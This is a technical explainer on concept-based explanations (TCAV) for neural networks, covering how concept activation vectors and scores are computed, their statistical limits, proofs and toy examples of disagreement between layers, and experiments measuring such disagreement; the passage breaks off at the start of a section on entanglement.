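# Reliability of concept-based explanations for neural networks across layers

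## What concept-attribution scores measure and how they are computed

Concept-based explanations describe what a trained neural network responds to in terms of properties people can name, such as stripes on an animal or irregular pigment in a skin lesion. The best-known method is Testing with Concept Activation Vectors (TCAV), which Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues introduced in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (2017). TCAV takes a concept, a class of images and one layer of the network, and returns a number between 0 and 1. This number measures something narrower than the concept's importance to the network, which is how readers tend to interpret it.

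### Networks, layers and activations

An image classifier turns a photograph into a set of class scores: one number for "zebra", one for "cab" and so on, with the highest number giving the prediction. The photograph enters as a long list of pixel values. The network transforms that list in stages, which are its layers. A typical layer multiplies the incoming numbers by weights, adds up the products and replaces any negative sum with zero. The resulting numbers are the layer's activations for that image, and they form the input to the next layer. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, write the whole arrangement in one line:

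$$a^{(0)} = x, \qquad a^{(l)} = f^{(l)}\big(a^{(l-1)}\big) \quad \text{for } l = 1, \dots, L$$

Here $x$ is the image, $f^{(l)}$ is the operation that layer $l$ performs, and $a^{(L)}$ is the list of class scores. The penultimate layer is the last layer before the final linear step that produces those scores.

Training sets a network's weights but does not assign a meaning to any single activation. A layer that outputs a 14-by-14 grid with 512 values at each position produces 100,352 activations per image. Those activations may well encode whether the photograph shows stripes, but nobody can find that information by inspecting them.

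### Why a heat map is not enough

An older way to explain a prediction is a heat map, or saliency map. In its simplest form, software computes how much the class score would change if each pixel changed slightly, and colours the photograph accordingly. If the map for a zebra photograph highlights the animal's flank, the network may have responded to stripes, to the contrast between black and white, to short hair or to the outline of a horse. All four occupy the same pixels, so the map cannot separate them. *α-TCAV* (Schnoor, Said and colleagues, 2026) and *Explaining Explainability* (Nicolson, Schut and colleagues, 2024) both say that a heat map gives the "where" but not the "what". Each map also covers only one photograph, so anyone who wants a conclusion about zebras in general has to look through many maps and form an impression.

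Kim and colleagues tested how accurate such impressions are. They trained networks on photographs with captions printed in the picture, using a set-up that let them know roughly whether the photograph or the caption drove the predictions. They then showed heat maps to 50 online workers, who correctly identified which of the two mattered more only 52% of the time, where guessing gives 50%. The workers were very confident about as often when they were wrong as when they were right. The test covered only two heat-map methods, both from 2017, and Kim and colleagues had invented a rival method. Elisha, Barkan and colleagues (2026), in *ConEx*, still say that heat maps struggle to connect pixels with meaningful concepts, and propose maps that show where each concept appears.

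People usually want to answer questions more like those in the textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023): did the "human" concept matter, did the "glass" concept matter, and which mattered more?

### The TCAV procedure, step by step

The analyst begins with a probe set of positive and negative example images. For the concept "striped", the positive examples might be photographs of striped shirts and awnings, and the negative examples a random selection of other photographs. The positive examples need not come from the network's training data, and "striped" need not be one of its classes. The probe set can also be small. Kim and colleagues sometimes used 30 pictures per concept from an image search engine, and Wenkmann and Garreau (2026), in *On the Variability of Concept Activation Vectors*, give an average of 50 images per concept for Broden, a widely used collection of labelled concept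 images.

Next the analyst picks a layer $l$, runs every probe image through the network up to that layer, and records the activations $a_l(x)$. A linear classifier then learns to tell the two piles apart. It looks for a vector $v_{C,l}$ and an offset $b$ such that

$$a_l(x) \cdot v_{C,l} + b > 0 \ \text{ for positive examples}, \qquad a_l(x) \cdot v_{C,l} + b \le 0 \ \text{ for negative examples.}$$

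Each image can be treated as a point in a space with one axis per activation. The classifier places a flat boundary between two clouds of points. The concept activation vector (CAV), $v_{C,l}$, is perpendicular to that boundary and points toward the side with the concept. The boundary rarely separates the clouds perfectly. CAV accuracy is the share of probe images held back during training that fall on the correct side; Nicolson and colleagues give 80 to 95% as typical.

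The analyst now turns to images of the class in question, here zebras, and computes for each one how the zebra score would change if its activations moved slightly along the CAV. Write $h_{l,k}$ for the rest of the network, from layer $l$ to the score of class $k$. The conceptual sensitivity of image $x$ is a directional derivative:

$$S_{C,k,l}(x) = \lim_{\epsilon \to 0} \frac{h_{l,k}\big(a_l(x) + \epsilon\, v_{C,l}\big) - h_{l,k}\big(a_l(x)\big)}{\epsilon} = \nabla h_{l,k}\big(a_l(x)\big) \cdot v_{C,l}$$

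The gradient $\nabla h_{l,k}$ gives, for each activation, how fast the class score rises as that activation rises. The sensitivity is the dot product of this gradient and the CAV. For example, suppose a layer has two activations and the CAV is (0.6, 0.8). If the gradient for one zebra photograph is (0.5, −0.2), the sensitivity is 0.30 − 0.16 = 0.14. For another photograph with gradient (−0.10, 0.05), it is −0.06 + 0.04 = −0.02. The sensitivity describes the effect of a small change to the activations inside the network, not to the photograph.

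The TCAV score is the share of class images with a positive sensitivity:

$$\text{TCAV}_{C,k,l} = \frac{\big|\{x \in X_k : S_{C,k,l}(x) > 0\}\big|}{|X_k|}$$

where $X_k$ is the set of images of class $k$. If the analyst uses 100 zebra photographs and 83 of them have a positive sensitivity to "striped", the score is 0.83.

### Random CAVs and the null score

Even a meaningless concept can get a score, because two random sets of photographs also yield a boundary and a CAV. Kim and colleagues therefore repeat the procedure, typically 500 times, with a new batch of random negatives each time, and test the scores against 0.5 with a two-sided t-test. In one middle layer of the network they studied, "dotted" received a high score for zebras but failed this test.

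In later work, Nicolson and colleagues train 30 CAVs per concept, plus a set of random CAVs that each separate one group of random images from another. The mean TCAV score of the random CAVs is the null score, which is often very close to 0.5. They treat a concept's influence as positive if its score is above the null score and negative if it is below. They call a concept significant if its scores differ from the random ones at p < 0.01. *E-TCAV* (2026) also uses 30 CAVs per concept, but with a looser threshold of 0.05.

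Passing such a test shows fairly little. Every repetition uses the same positive images, so the test accounts for chance variation in the negatives but not in the examples that define the concept. It also checks for a difference of any size. If 500 scores have a standard deviation of 0.2, their mean has a standard error of about 0.009, and a mean score of 0.53 is statistically significant.

### A share of images, not a size of effect

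The TCAV score is the fraction of sensitivities that are positive, and it ignores their magnitude. A score of 0.83 for stripes therefore does not mean that stripes supply 83% of the evidence for "zebra", or that removing them would lower the model's zebra score by any particular amount. If 83 sensitivities equal 0.01 and the other 17 equal −5, the average sensitivity is about −0.84, but the TCAV score is still 0.83. For the same reason, a concept with a score of 0.9 does not necessarily matter more than one with a score of 0.6.

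Kim and colleagues noted that one could use a measure that accounts for magnitude. *CEBaB* (2022), a study of how real-world concepts affect the predictions of language models, does this by using the raw derivative instead of the count.

A score of 0.5 may come from 100 sensitivities that are all close to zero, or from 50 strongly positive and 50 strongly negative ones. As Schnoor and colleagues point out, the formula also treats a sensitivity of exactly zero like a negative one, so a concept with no influence on any image would score 0, which normally indicates a negative influence.

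Only a linear step separates the penultimate layer from the class scores, so the gradient there is identical for every image. All zebra photographs therefore have the same sensitivity to a given CAV, and a single CAV gives a score of exactly 0 or 1. Nicolson and colleagues leave such layers out of their TCAV analysis for this reason. An analyst who averages over 30 CAVs can still obtain 0.83 if 25 of them give a score of 1, but that number is a share of CAVs, not of images.

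### Decoding, sensitivity and reliance

Discussions of these scores tend to conflate three questions: whether a classifier can detect the concept from the layer's activations, whether the class score changes when the activations move along the CAV, and whether the network depends on the concept when it classifies real images. A yes to any one of these does not imply a yes to the others.

CAV accuracy measures how well a concept can be decoded from a layer. Kim and colleagues plotted it layer by layer and found that colours were easy to decode throughout the network, while accuracy for more abstract concepts such as objects rose in later layers. Accuracy should be compared with a baseline that reflects the mix of examples, since guessing gives 50% when positives and negatives are equal in number, but always answering "no" gives 90% when there are nine negatives for every positive. A classifier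 can also do well by memorising its examples. *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) describes how researchers who study language models guard against this with control tasks, which assign random labels and check how well the classifier learns them.

A classifier's high accuracy in detecting a concept from a layer's activations does not show that the network uses the concept. Suppose one activation equals 1 when the image contains stripes and 0 otherwise, and every weight leading out of it is zero. A classifier can detect stripes from that activation without error, but the activation cannot affect the output. *Encoding, Decodability, and Use* (2026) states more generally that there are networks from which a classifier can recover a property even though setting that property to different values leaves the distribution of outputs unchanged.

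Trained networks also show this gap between what can be decoded from a layer and what affects the output. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) studied vision transformers, which process an image as a set of patches, trained to count objects. In the final layer, a classifier could accurately recover the count from the activations at the objects' patches, but replacing those activations no longer affected the prediction. In the middle layers, the same replacement flipped predictions, although classifiers could recover little about the count there. *Encoded Early, Used Late* (2026) found a similar gap in a language model that infers how expert its conversation partner is. This information was easiest to decode at layer 8 but affected the output only from around layer 36. In *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers* (2026), deleting two easily decoded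 quantities from the activations changed almost nothing, though those models had only two layers. Most TCAV studies examine convolutional networks, which none of these papers tested, so these results do not show how common the gap is in those studies, but they do rule out choosing a layer by CAV accuracy alone.

Conceptual sensitivity improves on decoding because it takes into account how the network computes its output from the activations. In the toy case above, sensitivity along the stripes axis is exactly zero, which is correct. Schnoor and colleagues accordingly use CAV accuracy to assess whether the network encodes a concept, and sensitivity to assess whether the network uses it for its prediction. But sensitivity does not by itself establish that the network uses the concept. A directional derivative describes the effect of a vanishingly small change to one layer's activations, along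 a vector found by a classifier. "The network relies on stripes to recognise zebras" is a claim about what would happen if the stripes in the photographs were different. These are different interventions, and Joshi and colleagues argue that a claim about an intervention needs evidence from that intervention.

A class can have positive sensitivity to a concept that never appeared with it in the training data. *Cause and Effect* (2021) examined AlexNet, an early image classifier, after training on photographs with printed captions. No dog photograph in the training data had the caption "cat", but at the fifth layer, the class "dog" had positive sensitivity to the concept "caption cat" for every image tested. One possible explanation is that the concept activation vector (CAV) partly encoded the presence of any caption.

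Nicolson and colleagues created synthetic images of coloured shapes in which only triangles could be red. The class "striped triangles" depends on texture and shape alone, but "red" received a high TCAV score for it. The network correctly classified all 2,374 test images with striped triangles, and Nicolson and colleagues conclude that it probably does not use red. This is plausible but not certain, because every red striped object in the dataset is a triangle, so a network that used red as an extra cue would make no mistakes either. Testing the network on red striped squares would be a more direct check.

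Testing whether a network relies on a concept requires changing or removing the concept and watching the output. Kim and colleagues did this by training four networks on captioned images of zebras, cabs and cucumbers, varying how often the caption matched the picture. They then tested the networks on photographs without captions. If accuracy held up, the network must have been using the picture. For cabs, accuracy held up in all four networks, and the TCAV score for the picture concept was high in all four. For cucumbers, accuracy without captions rose as the training captions became less reliable, and the TCAV score for the picture rose with it. These results show that TCAV can track reliance, but they cover only two classes and four networks. They also depend on a caption that the experimenters could simply leave out, which is harder to do with irregular pigment in a skin lesion.

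### What the analyst chooses

A TCAV score depends on the network and also on at least four decisions that the analyst makes.

- The layer. Computing CAVs at every layer of a large network is often impractical, and nothing in the method singles out one of them. Nicolson and colleagues favour layers near the output, on the grounds that activations there contain less irrelevant information and allow more complex concepts.
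- The probe images, negative as well as positive. Kim and colleagues sometimes replace the random negatives with images of rival concepts, so that "striped" means striped as opposed to dotted or meshed. That gives a different CAV under the same name.
- The classifier. Common choices are a support vector machine, logistic regression and the plain difference between the two piles' mean activations, which Schnoor and colleagues call the PatternCAV. *Navigating Neural Space* (2022) set up a case in which the network ignores the concept, so that the score should be 0.5. The sensitivity came out as zero for a pattern-based CAV, but for one taken from a classifier's weights it varied with a setting that should have had no effect.
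- The class images. The score is a share of whatever set $X_k$ contains, and a different sample of zebras can give a different share.

These scores raise three questions. The first is why the same network, concept and class might give 0.8 at one layer and 0.3 at another, how often this happens, and whether any remedy produces agreement without hiding a real difference between layers. The second is whether the scores can serve as validation evidence, meaning evidence that a medical system performs its intended task safely in its intended setting. Kim and colleagues already applied TCAV to a network that grades diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease, and a developer might want to present such scores as validation evidence. The third is whether findings about TCAV apply to clinical images. Most of them come from photographs of zebras and fire engines or from synthetic shapes, and they may not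 hold in clinical use.

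## Mathematical results on agreement between layers

Some disagreement between layers follows from how networks compute, regardless of the data. Nicolson and colleagues prove that a CAV at one layer has an exact equivalent at another only under narrow conditions. Their theorem does not imply that TCAV scores must conflict, because CAVs that are not equivalent can still give identical scores. In unusual cases, equivalent CAVs can also give opposite scores.

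### The definition and the theorem

Let $a$ be the activations at an earlier layer and $f$ the processing between that layer and a later one, so that the later layer's activations are $f(a)$. Let $v_1$ and $v_2$ be the CAVs for the same concept at the two layers. Nicolson and colleagues call them consistent if, for every input,

$$f(a + v_1) = f(a) + v_2$$

If the CAVs are consistent, adding $v_1$ to the activations at the earlier layer produces exactly the same activations at the later layer as adding $v_2$ there. The rest of the network then computes the same output, which is a good reason to treat the two vectors as versions of one concept.

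The same $v_2$ must work for every input, so $f(a + v_1) - f(a)$ must be the same for all images. Ordinary network operations such as the ReLU and the sigmoid break this rule. A ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, so adding 1 to an activation of 2 raises its output from 2 to 3, but adding 1 to an activation of −5 leaves the output at 0. A sigmoid squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Raising its input from 0 to 1 increases its output by 0.231, but raising the input from 3 to 4 increases the output by only 0.029.

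The theorem describes every $f$ that does satisfy the rule. It must have the form

$$f(a) = g(a) + Ma + b, \qquad \text{where } g(a + v_1) = g(a)$$

Here $Ma + b$ is a linear part plus a constant, and $g$ is periodic, so adding $v_1$ to the activations does not change the value of $g$.

Nicolson and colleagues prove this with calculus. Since $v_2$ is constant, differentiating the definition with respect to $a$ gives $f'(a + v_1) = f'(a)$, so the slope of $f$ repeats with every step of $v_1$. They split that slope into its average over one step, $M$, and a remainder that averages to zero. Integrating the average gives $Ma$, and integrating the remainder gives $g$, whose rises and falls cancel over each step.

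A shorter argument needs no derivatives, which is convenient because a ReLU has none at zero. Choose any matrix $M$ with $Mv_1 = v_2$ and define $g(a) = f(a) - Ma$. Then

$$g(a + v_1) = f(a) + v_2 - Ma - v_2 = g(a)$$

so $g$ is periodic. In the other direction, any $f$ of the stated form gives $f(a + v_1) - f(a) = Mv_1$, which is the same for every image. This also shows that one condition in the paper needs tightening. Nicolson and colleagues require $M$ to be non-zero, because a CAV cannot have zero length. In fact $Mv_1$ must be non-zero, since a non-zero matrix can still send $v_1$ to zero.

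A purely linear $f$ satisfies the condition, because a constant counts as periodic. Any other $f$ would need a part whose period exactly matches the CAV in length and direction. Nicolson and colleagues think this is unlikely, but they rely on experiments and do not prove that no trained network has such a part.

### How far the theorem reaches

The theorem covers all possible activations, including many that no zebra photograph produces. A ReLU behaves linearly as long as its input stays on one side of zero. Two CAVs could therefore have equivalent effects on every photograph in a TCAV test and still fail the definition because their effects differ on other activations.

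TCAV also asks for much less than equivalence. Write $h_2$ for the rest of the network from the later layer to the class score. By the chain rule, the sensitivities at the two layers are

$$S_1 = \nabla h_2\big(f(a)\big) \cdot J(a)\,v_1, \qquad S_2 = \nabla h_2\big(f(a)\big) \cdot v_2$$

where $J(a)$ is the matrix of derivatives of $f$, which converts a tiny step at the earlier layer into the resulting step at the later one. Both formulas contain the same gradient. The only difference is that the first uses the converted CAV, $J(a)v_1$, and the second uses the CAV trained at the later layer.

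TCAV scores depend only on the signs of $S_1$ and $S_2$, so the two layers' scores are equal if the signs match for every class image. Perpendicular concept vectors can give the same sensitivity. For example, if the gradient is (1, 1), the vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1) both give a sensitivity of 1. The scores can also be equal when the signs do not match, because each score is the fraction of class images with positive sensitivity. Out of 100 images, one layer might have positive sensitivities for only the first 50 and the other for only the last 50, and both would score 0.5.

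Consistency does not guarantee equal scores either, because its definition uses a full step along the CAV, while TCAV uses an infinitesimal one. Suppose the earlier activation $a$ maps to the later activation $f(a) = a + \sin(2\pi a)$, with $v_1 = v_2 = 1$, and the class score equals the later activation. Adding 1 to $a$ always adds 1 to $f(a)$, so the CAVs are consistent. But the slope of $f$ at $a = 0.5$ is $1 - 2\pi$, or about −5.28. If every class image has $a = 0.5$, the earlier layer's TCAV score is 0 and the later layer's is 1. This function is unlikely to occur in an image classifier. When $f$ is linear, consistent CAVs give identical sensitivities, because $J(a)v_1 = v_2$.

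Nicolson and colleagues infer that scores can vary across layers because the test at each layer uses a somewhat different version of the concept. The theorem shows that agreement between layers is not guaranteed, but whether two scores conflict depends on the concept, the class and the images.

### A small network with conflicting scores

A constructed example shows how a conflict arises. The first layer has one activation, $a$. The second has two:

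$$b_1 = \max(0, a), \qquad b_2 = \max(0, a - 2)$$

The class score is $b_1 - 3b_2$, which rises with $a$ up to $a = 2$ and then falls. Every negative probe image produces $a = 0$, every positive one $a = 1$, and every class image $a = 3$.

At the first layer, the positive probes lie to the right of the negative ones, so the CAV is +1. The class images lie where the class score decreases in $a$ and equals $a - 3(a - 2) = 6 - 2a$. The sensitivity is −2 for every class image, so the TCAV score is 0.

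At the second layer, the negative probes are at (0, 0) and the positive probes are at (1, 0), so the CAV is (1, 0). The gradient of the class score is (1, −3) everywhere. The sensitivity is therefore +1 for every class image, and the TCAV score is 1.

Both CAVs separate the probe images perfectly, so their accuracy gives no reason to prefer either. An analyst would conclude that the concept counts against the class if they tested only the first layer, but in favor of it if they tested only the second.

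The layers disagree because of $b_2$, which is active for the class images but zero for every probe image, so the second layer's CAV leaves it out. When $a$ rises slightly above 3, both $b_1$ and $b_2$ rise. The converted step is therefore (1, 1), which gives 1 − 3 = −2, the same result as in the first layer. The second layer's CAV raises $b_1$ alone, which moves a class image from (3, 1) to, say, (3.1, 1), a pair of activations that no value of $a$ can produce.

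If the class images are instead at $a = 0.5$, with everything else unchanged, $b_2$ is inactive, the converted step is (1, 0), and both sensitivities are +1. Both layers then score 1, so they no longer conflict. The CAVs are still just as inconsistent under the formal definition, because adding 1 to $a$ changes the second layer by (1, 0) when $a$ starts at 0 and by (1, 1) when it starts at 3.

Moving the positive probes also changes the CAV. If they lie at $a = 4$, their second-layer activations are (4, 2), and the CAV points along (2, 1).

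| Positive probes | Class images | Sensitivity, first layer | Sensitivity, second layer | TCAV scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $a = 1$ | $a = 3$ | −2 | +1 | 0 and 1 |
| $a = 1$ | $a = 0.5$ | +1 | +1 | 1 and 1 |
| $a = 4$ | $a = 3$ | −2 | −1 | 0 and 0 |
| $a = 4$ | $a = 0.5$ | +1 | −1 | 1 and 0 |

In this network, the first layer's sensitivity turns negative once the class images pass the bend at $a = 2$. The second layer's sensitivity turns negative only once the positive probes pass $a = 3$, where the class score has fallen back to its value at the negative probes. The layers conflict when only one of the two sensitivities is negative. This is a reason for caution when probe images look little like the class, as when striped awnings are used as probes for zebras, though a toy network can't show how often real layers conflict.

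Each score correctly describes the effect of a small change at its own layer. If stronger stripes in a photograph raise $a$, the first layer's score better predicts how the class score will change. But it is a poor predictor of what would happen if the stripes vanished, because lowering $a$ from 3 to 0 leaves the class score at 0.

### Conflict across a linear step

Layers can disagree even when the processing between them is linear. Suppose the first layer has activations $(a_1, a_2)$, the second has activations $(b_1, b_2) = (a_1, 10a_2)$, and the class score is $b_1 - 0.5b_2$.

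Suppose a classifier at the first layer has the boundary $a_1 + a_2 = 1$, so its CAV is (1, 1). The class score is $a_1 - 5a_2$, which gives a sensitivity of 1 − 5 = −4. At the second layer, the same boundary is $b_1 + 0.1b_2 = 1$ and the same class score is $b_1 - 0.5b_2$, so the CAV is (1, 0.1) and the sensitivity is 1 − 0.05 = +0.95. The TCAV score is therefore 0 at the first layer and 1 at the second.

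A consistent vector exists here, as the theorem guarantees for a linear step. It is (1, 10), and its sensitivity is −4, which agrees with the first layer. However, the classifier at the second layer won't necessarily return this vector, because a CAV taken from a boundary is perpendicular to that boundary. When a network stretches one axis, the perpendicular tilts away from that axis, while a real displacement tilts toward it. Logistic regression without a penalty on large weights produces exactly this mismatch when the two clouds of points overlap.

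The difference between the two groups' mean activations does not have this problem. If $f(a) = Ma + b$ and the group means differ by $d$ at the earlier layer, they differ by $Md$ at the later one, which is the consistent vector. *E-TCAV* uses a CAV of this kind, the SignalCAV. SignalCAVs from the same probe images therefore always agree across a linear step, whereas CAVs from a classifier's weights may not. This matters because rescaling steps are common. For example, the small network that Nicolson and colleagues trained on synthetic shapes has a rescaling step, batch normalisation, in every layer. Across a ReLU, however, even SignalCAVs can conflict. The CAVs in the earlier table are all differences of means, apart from their length.

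### Why the penultimate layer gives only 0 or 1

The collapse of single-CAV scores to 0 or 1 at the penultimate layer has a short proof, which *E-TCAV* sets out. The score for class $k$ is a linear function of the penultimate activations:

$$h_k(a) = w_k \cdot a + b_k$$

where $w_k$ holds the final weights for that class. The gradient of this expression is $w_k$, whatever the image, and the sensitivity is

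$$S_{C,k} = w_k \cdot v_C$$

The right-hand side is the same for every image, so either all class images have a positive sensitivity or none do. The TCAV score from one CAV is therefore 1 if $w_k \cdot v_C > 0$ and 0 otherwise, regardless of which images are used to compute it.

The same collapse happens at any layer with only linear steps after it. Many image classifiers end by averaging each channel over all positions in the image and then applying the final weights. Averaging is linear, so the collapse also happens at the output of the last convolutional block. RoBERTa, a language model, is an exception because its standard classification stage contains a non-linear step. *E-TCAV* therefore takes activations from after that step.

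The proof applies to class scores before the software converts them to probabilities. With more than two classes, the gradient of the probability $p_k$ is $p_k\big(w_k - \sum_j p_j w_j\big)$, which varies between images. The distinction also affects the interpretation of TCAV scores. If a step along the CAV raises the zebra score by 0.1 and the horse score by 0.5, TCAV gives "zebra" a score of 1, even though the step raises the probability of horse relative to zebra.

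*Testing concept-level audits of melanoma classifiers with diffusion counterfactuals* (Rahman, Islam and colleagues, 2026) reports the collapse in skin-cancer models. At the last layers of two convolutional networks, ResNet-50 and EfficientNet-B0, every TCAV run returned exactly 0 or 1, depending only on the angle between the CAV and the final weights. When the researchers ran the TCAV tool in Captum, a software package for explaining networks, with its default settings, 95.8% of the scores were exactly 0 or 1. An analyst unaware of the collapse could easily take such a score for overwhelming evidence, but even a dot product of 0.0001 would produce a score of 1.

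*Benchmarking Attribution Methods with Relative Feature Importance* (2019) also mixed the two kinds of score. It computed TCAV scores at the block layers of ResNet-50 and at the layer that holds the class scores, then averaged the TCAV scores from the layers that passed a significance test. At the class-score layer, the sensitivity for a class is one entry of the CAV, so the average combines shares of images with a score that depends only on the sign of that entry.

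### What a mean of 0.7 then means

Averaging over many CAVs gives scores between 0 and 1 even at these layers, but each score is a share of CAVs, not of images. For example, a mean of 0.7 over 30 CAVs means that 21 had a positive dot product with the final weights and nine did not.

What varies is the CAV itself, since each one comes from a different random sample of probe images. Schnoor and colleagues model the sensitivity of a single image as a normally distributed quantity with true value $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma/\sqrt{n}$, where $n$ is the number of randomly drawn probe images behind each CAV. The expected mean score is then

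$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{\sqrt{n}\,\mu}{\sigma}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. At the penultimate layer this formula covers the whole class, because all images share one sensitivity. A mean of 0.7 implies that $\sqrt{n}\,\mu/\sigma$ is about 0.52, so the true sensitivity is about half a standard deviation above zero. With four times as many probe images per CAV, the expected mean rises to 0.85, and with sixteen times as many it rises to 0.98. The network is the same throughout. At this layer, 0.7 measures how reliably the probe sample fixes the sign of the sensitivity, and an analyst can push it toward 1 by collecting more images, as long as the true sensitivity is positive.

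Wenkmann and Garreau prove that the variance of a CAV falls roughly in proportion to $1/N$ as the number $N$ of random images grows, but that the variance of the TCAV score need not fall with it where the true sensitivities are zero. In that case, each new CAV is equally likely to give a positive or negative sensitivity, however precise the CAV is. At an earlier layer, only some of the class images may have zero sensitivity. At the penultimate layer, either all of them do or none do, so adding class images does not make the score more stable.

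When every score is zero or one, the mean determines the standard deviation, so printing both adds no information. *E-TCAV* reports an example from a test on classifying photographs of faces by hair colour. For the concept "necktie" and the class "not blond", the last convolutional block of an Inception network scored 0.533 ± 0.507 with CAVs from a support vector machine. Sixteen ones and fourteen zeros give those figures. In the same test, a DenseNet layer that still has a non-linear step after it scored 0.452 ± 0.340. Zeros and ones with that mean would have a standard deviation of about 0.51, so some of the scores must lie between zero and one. Readers can often use this check to spot a collapsed layer in a published table.

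In that Inception network, the layer after the last block averages over positions, and the same concept scored 1.000 ± 0.000 there. Only linear steps follow each of these two layers, so each score is just the fraction of the 30 CAVs that fell on the positive side of the final weights. The gap between 0.533 and 1.000 is therefore not evidence of a change in how the network handles neckties.

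## Experiments that measure disagreement between layers

Nicolson and colleagues tested their theorem on trained networks and then counted how often TCAV scores conflict. They used images of skin lesions, photographs from ImageNet (a large collection sorted into 1,000 classes), and Elements, a synthetic dataset whose class rules they wrote themselves.

### Elements, a dataset with known rules

Each Elements image contains four shapes of varying size and position. In the simple version, a shape is a square, circle, triangle or plus, its colour is red, green or blue, and its texture is solid, spotted or striped. The standard version adds three colours and a fifth shape, the cross. Every combination of two or three properties is a class, such as "striped squares" or "solid red squares", so the simple version has 33 two-property classes and 36 three-property classes. An image can belong to several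 classes.

An ImageNet network may recognize zebras by their stripes, by the grass around them or by both. Nobody knows which rule it has learned, so there is nothing to check a TCAV score against. Elements includes the full set of combinations, which leaves a network few shortcuts to learn. A network that treated a cross as evidence for "solid red squares" would tend to confuse solid red crosses with solid red squares. The network trained on the standard version reached 99.98% accuracy on validation images, so it cannot make that mistake often. Nicolson and colleagues therefore expect "cross" to have a negative score or no significant score for this class, and a significantly positive score would be misleading.

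However, high accuracy only constrains the network's outputs on images like those in the dataset. TCAV moves the activations at one layer, possibly to values that no image produces. A positive score for "cross" could therefore be a correct derivative but still misrepresent how crosses in images affect the network's output.

Elements images are also quick to generate. Nicolson (2024), in *Towards useful interpretability for medical imaging*, reports a generation time of 0.004 seconds per image, compared with four seconds for CLEVR, an older dataset of rendered 3D shapes. A thousand images take four seconds instead of more than an hour, which helps when every experiment needs its own probe sets.

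### The consistency error

To check whether CAVs are at least equivalent on real images, Nicolson and colleagues measured how far two of them are from having the same effect:

$$\epsilon = \big\| f(a + v_1) - \big(f(a) + v_2\big) \big\|$$

As before, $f$ is the processing between the two layers, and $v_1$ and $v_2$ are the vectors at the earlier and later layers. An error of zero means both steps lead to the same activations at the later layer. Nicolson and colleagues scaled each step to 1% of the average length of that layer's activations, to keep the resulting activations within the range that real images produce.

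In the main experiment, on ResNet-50 and the concept "striped", they took $v_1$ from an ordinary CAV and compared several choices of $v_2$:

| Vector at the later layer | Construction | What its error indicates |
|---|---|---|
| Optimised CAV | Gradient descent minimises the error | A lower bound: the best match available |
| Ordinary CAV | A classifier separates striped images from random ones | The match that standard TCAV achieves |
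| Projected CAV | The earlier CAV goes through $f$ itself | Zero if $f$ preserves addition |
| Random CAV | A classifier separates two sets of random images | The match without a shared concept |
| Random direction | Every entry is a random number | The match without any images |

The optimised CAVs had the lowest error, followed by the ordinary CAVs and then the random ones. The projected CAVs also had a non-zero error, so the processing between these layers does not preserve addition.

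The optimised error was also above zero. Searches from different starting CAVs ended with almost identical errors, which suggests that they had found the minimum and that no exact match exists. Step length does not seem to explain the result, because the best length reduced the error only modestly when Nicolson and colleagues varied the later step between 0 and 2%. The random baselines are a rough upper bound, since a vector pointing away from the best match could have a larger error.

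The inconsistency therefore occurs for small steps from real activations, not only in the unusual cases the theorem includes. However, ordinary CAVs for "striped" match across layers better than chance. The experiment does not show how often TCAV scores disagree, because inconsistent CAVs can still give equal scores.

### Examples of conflicting scores

In the Elements network, the concept "cross" had a positive influence on the class "solid red squares" at the fourth of six layers and a negative influence at the fifth. The negative influence fits the class rule better. An analyst could not have detected the problem at the fourth layer from CAV accuracy, which exceeded 93% for the shape concepts at every layer tested.

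In ResNet-50, Nicolson and colleagues found that "striped" had a positive influence on the classes "tiger" and "leopard" at the last layer they tested, but the earlier layers showed no sensitivity to it. CAV accuracy was above 96% at all of them. An analyst who tested only an earlier layer would conclude that stripes do not matter for tigers.

The late layer's result looks more plausible for tigers but is surprising for leopards, which have spots. The late CAV may respond to patterned fur in general, or the network may really raise the leopard score when it detects stripes. ImageNet has no known rule that could show which explanation is correct.

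### How often layers disagree

These are selected examples. To measure how common such conflicts are, Nicolson and colleagues defined a layer consistency score for each pair of a concept and a class. It compares the number of layers with a TCAV score above the null score, $n_+$, with the number below it, $n_-$:

$$\frac{|n_+ - n_-|}{n_+ + n_-}$$

If four of five layers are above the null score and one is below, the result is (4 − 1)/5 = 0.6. A result of 1 means that all layers agree on the direction of the influence, and 0 means that they split evenly. In the 0.6 example, two layers picked at random from the five would conflict 40% of the time.

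| | Elements | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Concept–class pairs | 690 | 96 |
| Mean layer consistency score | 0.841 | 0.868 |
| Complete disagreement (score of 0) | 5.5% | 2.1% |
| Score of about 0.5 or lower | 23% | 14% |

Layers usually agree. If each of eight layers were equally likely to score above or below the null, independently of the others, the mean would be about 0.27. The observed means imply that, for an average pair, about 92 to 93% of layers fall on the majority side. But exceptions are common enough to matter to someone who tests a dozen concepts at one layer, especially since they can't be identified from that layer alone.

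The ImageNet figures come from one network and only six classes: zebra, leopard, tiger, car wheel, acoustic guitar and academic gown. Nicolson and colleagues tested 16 concepts, from "striped" to "waterfall", at eight layers. The 2.1% is two of the 96 class-concept pairs. A 95% confidence interval would run from about 0.3% to 7% even if the pairs were independent, which they are not, because all six classes share the same CAVs. Seven pairs scored below 0.2, so five more came close to an even split, such as four layers against three. The Elements figures cover all 69 classes and all ten concepts of the simple version, but a small network trained on coloured shapes may not represent larger ones.

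The layer consistency score also does not account for how far TCAV scores are from the null score. With a null score of 0.5, TCAV scores of 0.49 and 0.51 count as a conflict, while 0.51 and 0.99 count as agreement. *E-TCAV* proposes a layer agreement score that depends on the distance between two layers' TCAV scores. For one concept, it is the fraction of thresholds from 0 to 1 that have both TCAV scores on the same side. Only thresholds between the two scores separate them, so this fraction equals one minus their absolute difference. It is 0.98 for the first pair and 0.52 for the second. The same TCAV scores can therefore show high agreement by one measure and low agreement by the other.

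### Entanglement: the red triangles

A CAV labelled with one concept may also respond to another, which Nicolson and colleagues call entanglement. They studied it with three versions of Elements. In the first, all combinations of colour, shape and texture were equally likely. In the second, only triangles could be red, but triangles could also be other colours. In the third, all triangles were red and nothing else was.

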